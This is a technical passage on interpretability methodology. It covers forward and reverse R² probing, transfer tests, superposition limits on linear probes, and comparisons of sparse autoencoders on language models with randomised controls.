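In the proof, each factor is an average over infinitely many random units. Approximating it with an average over m of them gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/m. As with random Fourier features, this fast rate helps only if the factors suit the kernel, which here means that R is modest. The proposition covers k-thresholding but not, strictly, k-winner-take-all codes, because their units' outputs depend on one another.

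### Predicting the activations from the factors

Reverse R² runs the regression backwards. It uses the factors to predict every activation and measures the share of the total variance that the predictions capture:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖z − ẑ(g)‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖²

where ẑ(g) is the best linear prediction of z from g. The idea comes from neuroscience. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar compared vision models with recordings from primate brains. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units poorly. Between two brains, there was no such asymmetry.

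If two of 100 units with equal variance each encode a different factor, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with both factors, a linear probe recovers the factors perfectly (forward R² = 1). But the factors explain only 2% of the variance in the activations (reverse R² = 0.02).

Reverse R² also has a ceiling that depends on the network. A linear function of r factors can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions hold more variance than the top r principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest, then

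R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (λ_1 + … + λ_m)

A reverse R² of 0.2 is therefore low if the ceiling is 0.9 but close to the ceiling if it is 0.25. Dividing the reverse R² by the ceiling, C_r, gives the share of the ceiling reached.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading directions follow the factors. We keep the top r principal components, rescale them to equal variance and compute reverse R² on them. This gives the average share of each component's variance that is linear in the factors, regardless of how much variance the components held before rescaling.

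Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores are not enough to establish one. In the paper's benchmarks, some untrained networks score higher than trained ones.

### Trained and untrained networks

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation with two known factors, which they passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small neural network of varying width. With random weights, the network's forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100 units, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. In networks of 1,024 units trained to output the factors, forward R² was 1.000 whether or not training penalised large weights, but reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. This is probably because reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so the penalty pushes the factors into high-variance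 directions.

The other two scores separated these networks less well. At 1,024 units, the random network's top two components held about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 was roughly 80% of the maximum possible. Its spectral concentration was 0.71, up from 0.16 at 4 units.

The main experiment used DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. The researchers drew 10,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and tried to read the 12 position coordinates from the model's 768-number summary of each image. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, forward R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Tuning the penalty raised the untrained model's score to 0.66, so much of the apparent gap came from the probe's settings. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one, and the choice of penalty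 hardly affected either score.

The table compares trained and untrained versions of DINOv3 on these scenes and on four public datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels, and the other three show single objects with a few controlled factors. The probes used a tuned penalty except on CelebA.

| Images | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
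|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.27 |

On the cartoons and the photographs, the factors explained a much larger share of the variance after training, but still less than a third of the ceiling. On the last three datasets, reverse R² was higher without training. In these images, an object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, so an untrained network whose activations stay close to its input can score highly without having learned anything. Reverse R² on raw, shrunken pixels was 0.84 for 3D Shapes, compared with 0.17 for the cartoon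 scenes.

Reverse R² also depends on how the factors are coded. On 3D Shapes, the trained version's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained version's when the researchers coded cyclic factors as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 higher when they coded every factor as a single number. Reverse R² therefore needs an untrained control and a factor coding chosen in advance. A higher reverse R² also doesn't mean a better model. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), perhaps because a larger model also represents more information besides the factors.

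### The circle code under the same tests

We also calculated these scores ourselves for the circle code from earlier, in which m evenly spaced units each respond to an arc and k = 2 are active at a time. The first pair of factors is the input's coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and the second pair is cos 2θ and sin 2θ.

| Factors | m | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
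|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 8 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Angle | 64 | 0.999 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Double angle | 8 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Double angle | 64 | 0.997 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 0 |

Widening the code makes the two coordinates easier to read with a linear probe, but the share of the code's variance that they explain linearly falls to about 4/m. The extra units let the code vary in many more directions, and a linear function of the two coordinates can account for only two of them.

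The angle is the only thing that varies in this input, so it determines the code. The other 94% of the variance at m = 64 also comes from the angle, through functions that are not linear in the coordinates. A low reverse R² therefore doesn't show that a layer mostly represents something else. A researcher can test whether the factors explain the remaining variance by using a nonlinear model to predict the activations from them. If that model does much better than the linear one, the extra variance it explains comes from nonlinear functions of the same factors.

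Spectral concentration separates the two pairs of factors because the code's top two components follow the angle and are uncorrelated with the double angle. This ordering comes from the geometry of the input rather than from training, since neighbouring inputs share a unit. A high spectral concentration, like a high forward R², can therefore occur in an untrained code.

The distinction is also fragile at m = 64, because the top two components hold 6.44% of the variance and the next two, which follow the double angle, hold 6.39%. With only a few thousand random inputs, sampling noise would mix them, and the measured scores for both pairs of factors would fall between 0 and 1. Random directions would probably change the ordering too, because the units next to the widest gaps would dominate the top components. When the variances are this close, reporting the scores over a range of components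 is better than relying on the top r.

Reverse R² measures how much of the code is linear in the factors, and spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along its highest-variance directions. The share of the ceiling is high whenever the factors explain nearly as much variance as any r directions could. In a code with a flat spectrum, this can be true of many unrelated properties at once.

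### Fit the probe in one condition and test it in another

A transfer test fits a probe under some conditions and scores it under others. Ordinary held-out data come from the same conditions as the training data, so a probe on a random code can do well on them by learning each condition separately.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general measure in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. The measure, cross-condition generalisation performance, is a probe's accuracy on conditions that were left out when it was fitted. They recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with eight conditions. Each of four images appeared in two contexts, with a different combination of correct response and reward in each. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each division, such as the one by context, is a yes-or-no property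 that a probe could try to read.

If each condition produces a random pattern of activity across many neurons, a linear probe can read all 35 properties, but it performs at chance on conditions left out of training, because the patterns for the training conditions contain no information about the others. If switching context changes the activity in the same way with or without a reward, a probe for context fitted on rewarded conditions also works on unrewarded ones.

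In recordings from monkeys, a probe read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy after an image appeared, but it transferred at chance. A probe on the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared was also about 90% accurate, and it transferred with about 80% accuracy. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, transfer scores for context were 7 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the brain area, while ordinary decoding showed no significant difference. Transfer was therefore more closely related to the monkeys' behaviour than decoding accuracy was, though the evidence is correlational.

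Bernardi and colleagues got an even clearer result from an artificial network, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two equal groups, and probes on the network's last hidden layer could distinguish the groups almost perfectly in every case. Only the probes for the two divisions used in training transferred significantly better than probes on random patterns would. A researcher who tested any of the other 33 with an ordinary probe might have concluded that the network had learned a concept that played no part in its training.

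The circle code also fails a transfer test described in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*. The test fits a probe to separate the top of a ring from the bottom using only points on the left, then evaluates it on the right. If the ring lies flat in a plane, the probe transfers well. In the 64-unit code, 30 of the 32 arcs on the right activate only units that were silent during fitting. With the usual penalty on large weights, those units get a weight of zero, so the probe gives all 30 arcs the same answer. Its accuracy is at most 53%, compared with 100% for a linear probe on the two raw coordinates. The same code had a spectral concentration of 0.999 for these coordinates, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other.

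That study used the measure on monkeys reaching for eight targets arranged in a ring. When the researchers blocked signals from the cerebellum, activity in the motor cortex spread over more dimensions and transfer scores fell. One monkey also became worse at applying an adjustment learned for one target to neighbouring targets.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3 on the same cartoon layouts drawn in two styles, underwater and American West. They fitted probes on one style and tested them on the other. With the change of style, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model's advantage stayed almost the same, at 0.40 before the change and 0.42 after.

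These are correlations, which ignore errors of scale. The raw R² across styles was −58.8, because the activations have different scales in the two styles. After the researchers rescaled the probe's output using half of the new data, R² was 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 without training. The R² values come from a different set of DINOv3's activations than the correlations. The probe's directions transferred to some extent, but the probe was unusable in the new style without recalibration.

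Transfer tests also need untrained controls. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with training and 0.31 without. For ResNet-50, an older type of vision network, the correlation was higher without training (0.46) than with it (0.27).

The result of a transfer test also depends on which new condition is chosen. On the three single-object datasets, the researchers held out half of the combinations of two factors, and the scores stayed close to their ordinary values, even for untrained networks. On a set of cartoon faces, they fitted probes on a limited range of face sizes and tested them outside it. R² was 0.96 for the trained network and 0.20 for the untrained one. In the same kind of test on skin hue, the probes failed on both networks.

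A score far below chance is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a classifier fitted to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of a prey the person was chasing, but 0.32 for a prey the person had not chosen, significantly below the 0.5 expected by chance. The activity encoded the person's own position and the unchosen prey's position along a similar axis, but with left and right reversed.

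### Important properties can have little variance

Reverse R² and spectral concentration both depend on variance, which is a poor measure of importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step was the same kind of linear classification for each. Yet the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

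This is partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap. There are also several ways to compute a nonlinear property, and a network that mixes them spreads the property over many directions.

This objection rules out reading reverse R² as a measure of use. It does less damage to the weaker claim that a property organises the activations, because that is a claim about variance. Variance can also affect later learning. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that biases in learned representations affect which properties a model relies on when it learns a further task.

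Rare properties also tend to have a low reverse R² because they contribute little variance. A unit that is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25 if the concept occurs in half of the inputs, but only about 0.01 if it occurs in 1% of them. In a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 uncorrelated units of equal variance, a concept with its own unit would have a reverse R² of about 0.00001. Examining individual units makes more sense for a single concept in a wide sparse code.

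Curved encodings also score low. Besides the circle of weekdays, Lee and colleagues list language models that place numbers and the elements of the periodic table on spirals. If a layer did nothing but space the seven days evenly around a circle, reverse R² would be 0.33 with the days coded as the numbers 1 to 7, but 1 with the days coded as a sine and a cosine. A researcher who suspects a particular curve can include it in the factors. For curves that nobody has guessed, Kutluozen and colleagues suggest methods such as kernel principal component analysis.

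### When a linear code defeats the probe

A linear probe can also fail on activations that are an exact weighted sum of the factors. This happens under superposition, where a network stores more factors than it has activations and relies on only a few being active at once.

Suppose three factors have values between 0 and 1, and there are only two activations. Each active factor adds its value times its own direction to the activations, and the three directions lie 120° apart. At most two factors are active at a time. We want to know whether factor 1 is above 0.5.

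During fitting, factor 1 appears only together with factor 2, and all other inputs combine factors 2 and 3. A linear probe can classify all these inputs correctly with a w at right angles to factor 2's direction. This w gives factor 1 a positive weight and factor 3 an equal negative weight, which causes no errors as long as the two never occur together. When they do, factor 3 lowers the probe's score, and the probe classifies an input as positive only if factor 1 exceeds factor 3 by more than 0.5. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

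No other w would solve the problem, because in a plane only w = 0 is at right angles to two different directions that are not opposite each other. A nonlinear method can still tell which factors are active and how strongly, because each point in the plane lies between exactly two of the three directions. Reverse R² is 1 because the factors determine the activations linearly. A low forward score with a high reverse score is therefore a reason to suspect superposition.

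Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation, where the activations are a weighted sum of the factors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each factor. If a_j is the direction of factor j and b_i is the probe for factor i, the probe's output is

b_i · z = Σ_j g_j (b_i · a_j)

Every term with j ≠ i is interference from another factor. Suppose there are p factors, at most q of them active at once. A nonlinear method can recover the factors from a number of activations proportional to q log(p/q). Garg and colleagues proved that for linear probes that must work on every possible combination, the number has to grow at least as fast as (q²/log q) · log(p/q). Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the probe's output doesn't significantly help.

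In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million factors, 100 of them active at a time. They get about 920 activations for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear probes. A typical language model layer has 4,096. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they show how the requirements scale but not whether a real layer meets them.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, replies that networks don't need to handle the worst combination. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign and adds up. For random directions and a typical input, much of it cancels, and the number of activations only has to grow in proportion to q log p. Without noise, it is enough to have

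(2q/ε²) · ln(2p/δ)

activations for all p readings to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same million factors, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 15,300. That is still more than 4,096, but it is a requirement on a million probes at once.

A researcher usually fits one probe. With random directions and active factors equal to 1, the interference in its reading has a standard deviation of about √(100/4096), or 0.16. With a detection threshold of 0.7, the probe misses fewer than 3% of the inputs where its factor is active and gives about one false alarm for every 26 correct detections, even though the factor is active in only one input in 10,000. By this estimate, superposition alone need not make a single probe unreliable on typical inputs.

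Unusual combinations are harder for a probe. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they often occur together. This overlap helps a probe on ordinary text but may mislead it on "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of shift in simulations where the task was to predict whether factor 1 was above 0.5. Factor 1 occurred only with one half of the other factors during fitting, and only with the other half during testing.

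They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which takes each input separately and searches for a small set of factors that add up to its activations. When the search used the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 factors. When sparse coding had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 factors, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more factors, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the probe.

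Probes on sparse autoencoder codes did not consistently outperform probes on the activations themselves. Replacing the autoencoders' encoders with the slower search did not fix this, because the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions. Switching to a learned sparse code therefore does not reliably fix a probe that fails on new combinations.

On eight text-classification tasks using activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These tasks don't withhold any combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. So we don't yet know how often superposition makes probes fail on real language models.

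## Inspect the units of a sparse autoencoder against random versions

People train sparse autoencoders mainly hoping that each unit will stand for one concept, so that the active units show what a layer represents. A high probe score on the whole code is weak evidence for this, because a random code can also score well even though its units have no clear meaning. To show that the units are meaningful, a researcher has to examine them one or a few at a time and compare them with the units of a random version.

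### Learned directions instead of random ones

A sparse autoencoder processes a layer's activation vector x in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant for each unit, which gives one number per unit. There are usually many more units than activations.
2. A sparsifying rule, such as TopK or BatchTopK, keeps a few of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each unit its own learned threshold. The result is the code z.
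3. The decoder has a direction d_j for each unit and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j, plus a constant.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The first two steps of a TopK autoencoder are nearly the same as the fly's expansion and competition, except that the autoencoder learns its directions.

Superposition is the reason to hope that each unit will represent one concept. If a layer's activations are sums of a few feature directions, an autoencoder that rebuilds them from a few units may do best by learning those same directions. Training does not guarantee this, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the decoder's directions only as candidates for the network's features.

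As explained earlier, Lemma 1 still applies to the pattern of active units in a TopK code with learned directions, but the theorems that assume random directions do not. Training provides a different reason to expect readable properties. Suppose a linear probe can already read a property from the layer as w · x + b. Replacing x with x̂ gives

w · x̂ + b = Σ_j (w · d_j) z_j + constant

Applying the original probe w to the reconstruction x̂ gives a linear probe on the code, with weight w · d_j on unit j. Its output differs from the original probe's by w · (x − x̂). An autoencoder that reconstructs the layer well therefore keeps most linearly readable properties readable, whatever its units mean, except those along directions it reconstructs badly. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the layer's total variance that x̂ captures. Even when explained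 variance is 85%, a property with little variance could be in the missing 15%.

### Many readable properties, few interpretable units

Suppose 5% of the units in a random code are active at a time, and a property is true of half the inputs. If the cells are small, about half of them lie where the property holds, so information about the property is spread over about half the units. Each unit fires for 5% of inputs on average, so a unit that fires only when the property holds will fire in an average of 0.05/0.5 = 10% of those cases. Covering all of them takes at least ten such units.

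A learned code could instead have a single unit that fires exactly when the property holds. A linear probe on all the units can be nearly perfect for both codes. A probe on only one unit is 100% accurate on the learned code but only 55% accurate on the random one, where it correctly classifies a tenth of the positive cases and all of the negative ones.

With many input dimensions, the cells are wide and few units fire for only one answer. For example, the property might be whether the first coordinate is positive in the fly-sized code from earlier. We estimate that even the best unit is wrong about 14% of the times it fires, and it classifies about 54% of inputs correctly on its own. A readout of all 2,000 units gets about 90% right. Someone who looked up the readout's most heavily weighted unit might call it a detector for the property, although it misses more than 90% of the inputs that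 have the property.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept is concentrated in a few units by fitting the probe to only a few, often the one or five whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. High accuracy suggests that the concept is concentrated.

The test is easier for a random code than the 55% suggests, for two reasons. A wide code has many units to choose from, and some will correlate with the concept by chance. Many versions of the test also pool each unit's activity over a whole text, so even a unit that rarely fires can be active in many texts. A unit that fires on 0.22% of tokens, the average for 160 active units out of 73,728, would fire at least once in about 20% of 100-token texts if its firings were independent. A sparse-probing score therefore has to be compared with a random code's score as well as with guessing.

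### Freeze part of the autoencoder at random values

Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison with three partly random versions. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the encoder. The second, which they call soft-frozen, trains the decoder's directions too but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder's directions at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

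They trained all versions on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them on four measures. Besides explained variance and sparse probing, they used an interpretability score and a causal editing test. The abstract compares random with fully trained versions as follows: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the sparse-probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single random version did that well on everything. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active units:

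| Version | Explained variance | Probe on one unit | Probe on five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen encoder is the closest of these to the fly code, because random directions determine which inputs make each unit fire. Its lead over guessing is about two thirds of the trained version's in both probing tests, which is a lot for random units. With five units, the frozen encoder is wrong 27% of the time, compared with 15% for the trained version.

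The difference is also clear when people try to interpret the units. For each of 200 units, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activated the unit and asked for a short description. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the unit (half did). Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units scored above 0.7. Some of these had descriptions as specific as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so a few good examples are not evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

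The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained version overall, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within its reach, at a cosine of 0.8 or more, is below 1 in 10^315, and they infer that it can succeed without learning meaningful directions. However, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that start. The nearest of 73,728 random directions in this layer would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the target. The soft-frozen decoder therefore has a lot of room to learn, and its encoder is unrestricted. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

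The causal editing test replaces some of the units' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan without changing other facts about it. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of the same model, the trained version scored 0.51 and the frozen encoder 0.49, so the test may be unable to distinguish any two autoencoders there. The test also trains a mask to select which units to swap. Like a full linear probe, the mask can combine many units that mean little individually.

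Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Across two models, three layers and several versions, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the random version in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-unit probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance. The results support the conclusion that an autoencoder with largely random units can score well on these tests, but not that it matches a trained one. The gap between a trained autoencoder and a random version is therefore more informative than the trained autoencoder's score alone.

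### A fully random autoencoder does worse

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) randomised both the encoder and decoder of a public autoencoder with 16,384 units for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. A single threshold for all units kept the average number of active units at about 125, as in the trained version. A second control kept the trained encoder and shuffled the decoder's directions among the units.

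| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five units | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| The same on 113 tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or interpretability scores, because these tests use only the encoder. Good scores on them therefore cannot show that the decoder's directions are meaningful. The fully random autoencoder scored worse than the trained one on every test, but Chanin warns that its probing scores of about 0.75 are high enough for someone to mistake it for a weak but useful autoencoder.

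Causal editing failed completely here, whereas a frozen random encoder did fairly well in the previous experiment. This is probably because Korznikov and colleagues trained a decoder to suit the random encoder. Such a decoder can turn an edited code into sensible activations, even though nobody has trained the units to represent anything.

Chanin also measured how much the scores vary when the same test is rerun with a different random seed. On a larger autoencoder for this layer, two single runs of one-unit probing had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. By that standard, the difference between 0.72 and 0.64 is reliable, but the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 could be noise. Two other popular tests, which measure how well switching off units removes a concept, gave lower scores as training went on. They would therefore favour untrained autoencoders, and Chanin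 recommends not using them.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a transformer that models the course of people's diseases. A code built from random directions and a top-k rule, which is nearly a fly code, left 67% of the layer's variance unexplained, while a sparse autoencoder left 0.2%. The random units still scored higher than the autoencoder's on some measures of how strongly a typical unit is associated with particular contexts, so a unit can be selective without being part of a good description of the layer.

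### Test recovery when the features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 units and set how many should be active. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

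When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly. When some features were much more common than others, as is realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell which had recovered more features.

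Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active units leaves training fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the activations. This rule alone cannot explain a good code, since random directions with the same rule would recover nothing. TopK had no such advantage on real activations. Its frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one, as they did for the other types of autoencoder.

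Sparse probing gives some information about recovery. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on more realistic artificial data, in which some features can be active only when others are, and compared their probing scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. For properties made from combinations of features, the rank correlation was 0.82 when the probes used 16 units. But when the property was a single feature, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore more useful for identifying bad autoencoders than for ranking good ones.

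### Randomise the model and train the autoencoder

The controls so far randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on language models with random weights. This tests whether the units reflect anything the model learned, rather than patterns in the text.

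The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, randomised in several ways. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another did the same but kept the trained word vectors, and a third used the models as they were before training. A further control fed the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, which destroyed any connection between a token and its activations.

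In the largest model, interpretability scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in small models. The two versions also often had similar measures of reconstruction.

A random network can give these results because it is still a fixed function of its input. If the word vectors are sums of a few directions, x = Dg, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)g. This changes the factors' directions but not which factors are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. More simply, every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, so a unit can learn to fire on that token.

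Heap and colleagues found that this mostly happens. They measured how widely each unit's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it stayed narrow, so most units responded to one or a few specific tokens. But a wide spread alone does not show that a unit is abstract, because the spread was also wide in the control with fresh random vectors, whose units made no sense.

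The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference because "fires on the word 'file'" is an easy description to test. The score also doesn't measure whether a unit covers a whole concept. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of texts, and a unit fires on a tenth of those and no others. If we use the concept's name as the unit's description, the description correctly predicts every text that activates the unit. It is also correct for about 99% of the other texts, because few of them contain the concept. So the unit scores above 99% even though it misses 90% of the texts that contain the concept.

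### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Several people responded to Heap and colleagues' paper in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. One blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that units from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Another pointed out that all three sample units for random models in the paper's appendix were single-token units. They also described a unit that tracks a token's position, and said no autoencoder trained on a random transformer would have a unit like that.

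The discussion also quotes a control from Anthropic's first paper on the subject, in 2023. Its researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many units that fired on a single token, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. They could not make sense of these other units, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues agree that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random models in that case.

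These replies are mostly compatible with the result they answer. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned something from the trained model. The defenders' strongest evidence is what the units respond to, which the average score leaves out. One participant went further than the defenders and was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

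Board games give a clearer answer because researchers know which properties matter. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used models trained only on the move sequences of chess and Othello games. The chess model trained on 16 million human games and predicts legal moves 99.8% of the time. Heap and colleagues recount that autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in this model than in one with random weights. They suggest that text may be different because rare words already correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to a rare symbol in the input. If so, the random-model control matters most for properties that one can almost identify from individual words.

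*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a clear difference between trained and random models on language, using a method that looks for concepts in individual activations without an autoencoder. Average scores in three models were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. Of 175 concepts, none passed the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. A search without a list of concepts returned one candidate from all three random models, and it fired on unrelated words such as "widely" and "itched". Because the scores are for particular concepts, a unit that responds to a single word gets less credit than it would in a test that accepts any easy description.

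### Compare with probes that don't use the autoencoder

Random controls show whether learning made the units better, but not whether the autoencoder is useful. In the 113-task comparison described earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes brought no average benefit and beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets whose test data differed from the training data, with changes such as translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the layer's activations generalised better than the probes on the autoencoder's units. One might expect interpretable units to help in this setting, because a unit for the right concept should still work when the data change.

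One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single unit, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", almost always ranked sentences with the phrase above those without it, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the unit did not fire at all on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for English text, but the unit did not detect the concept in general. Anyone who names a unit after a concept should test it on other ways of expressing that concept.

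A description can also be wrong when the unit is good. A unit that identified places in Italy almost perfectly had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". By contrast, a unit that responded to strings of numbers helped identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, probably through a quirk of the dataset.

Individual units were still sometimes useful. One appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a standard grammar dataset really were ungrammatical. To get better labels, the researchers took a majority vote of three language models, which differed from the original labels in 25% of cases. In those cases, the single unit was right more often than a probe on 128 units, which in turn beat an ordinary probe, logistic regression on the dense activations. This is possibly because a probe with a single weight can't easily learn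 the errors in the labels. But the researchers could also use the ordinary probe to find mislabelled sentences, so they didn't need an autoencoder to discover the problem.

Other teams have reported better results. Researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoder probes using each unit's highest value across a text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this procedure on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens, so part of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

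### Train the autoencoder again

If a unit reflects something definite in the activations, it should reappear after retraining the autoencoder from a different random start. Random directions would not reappear, because two of them in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

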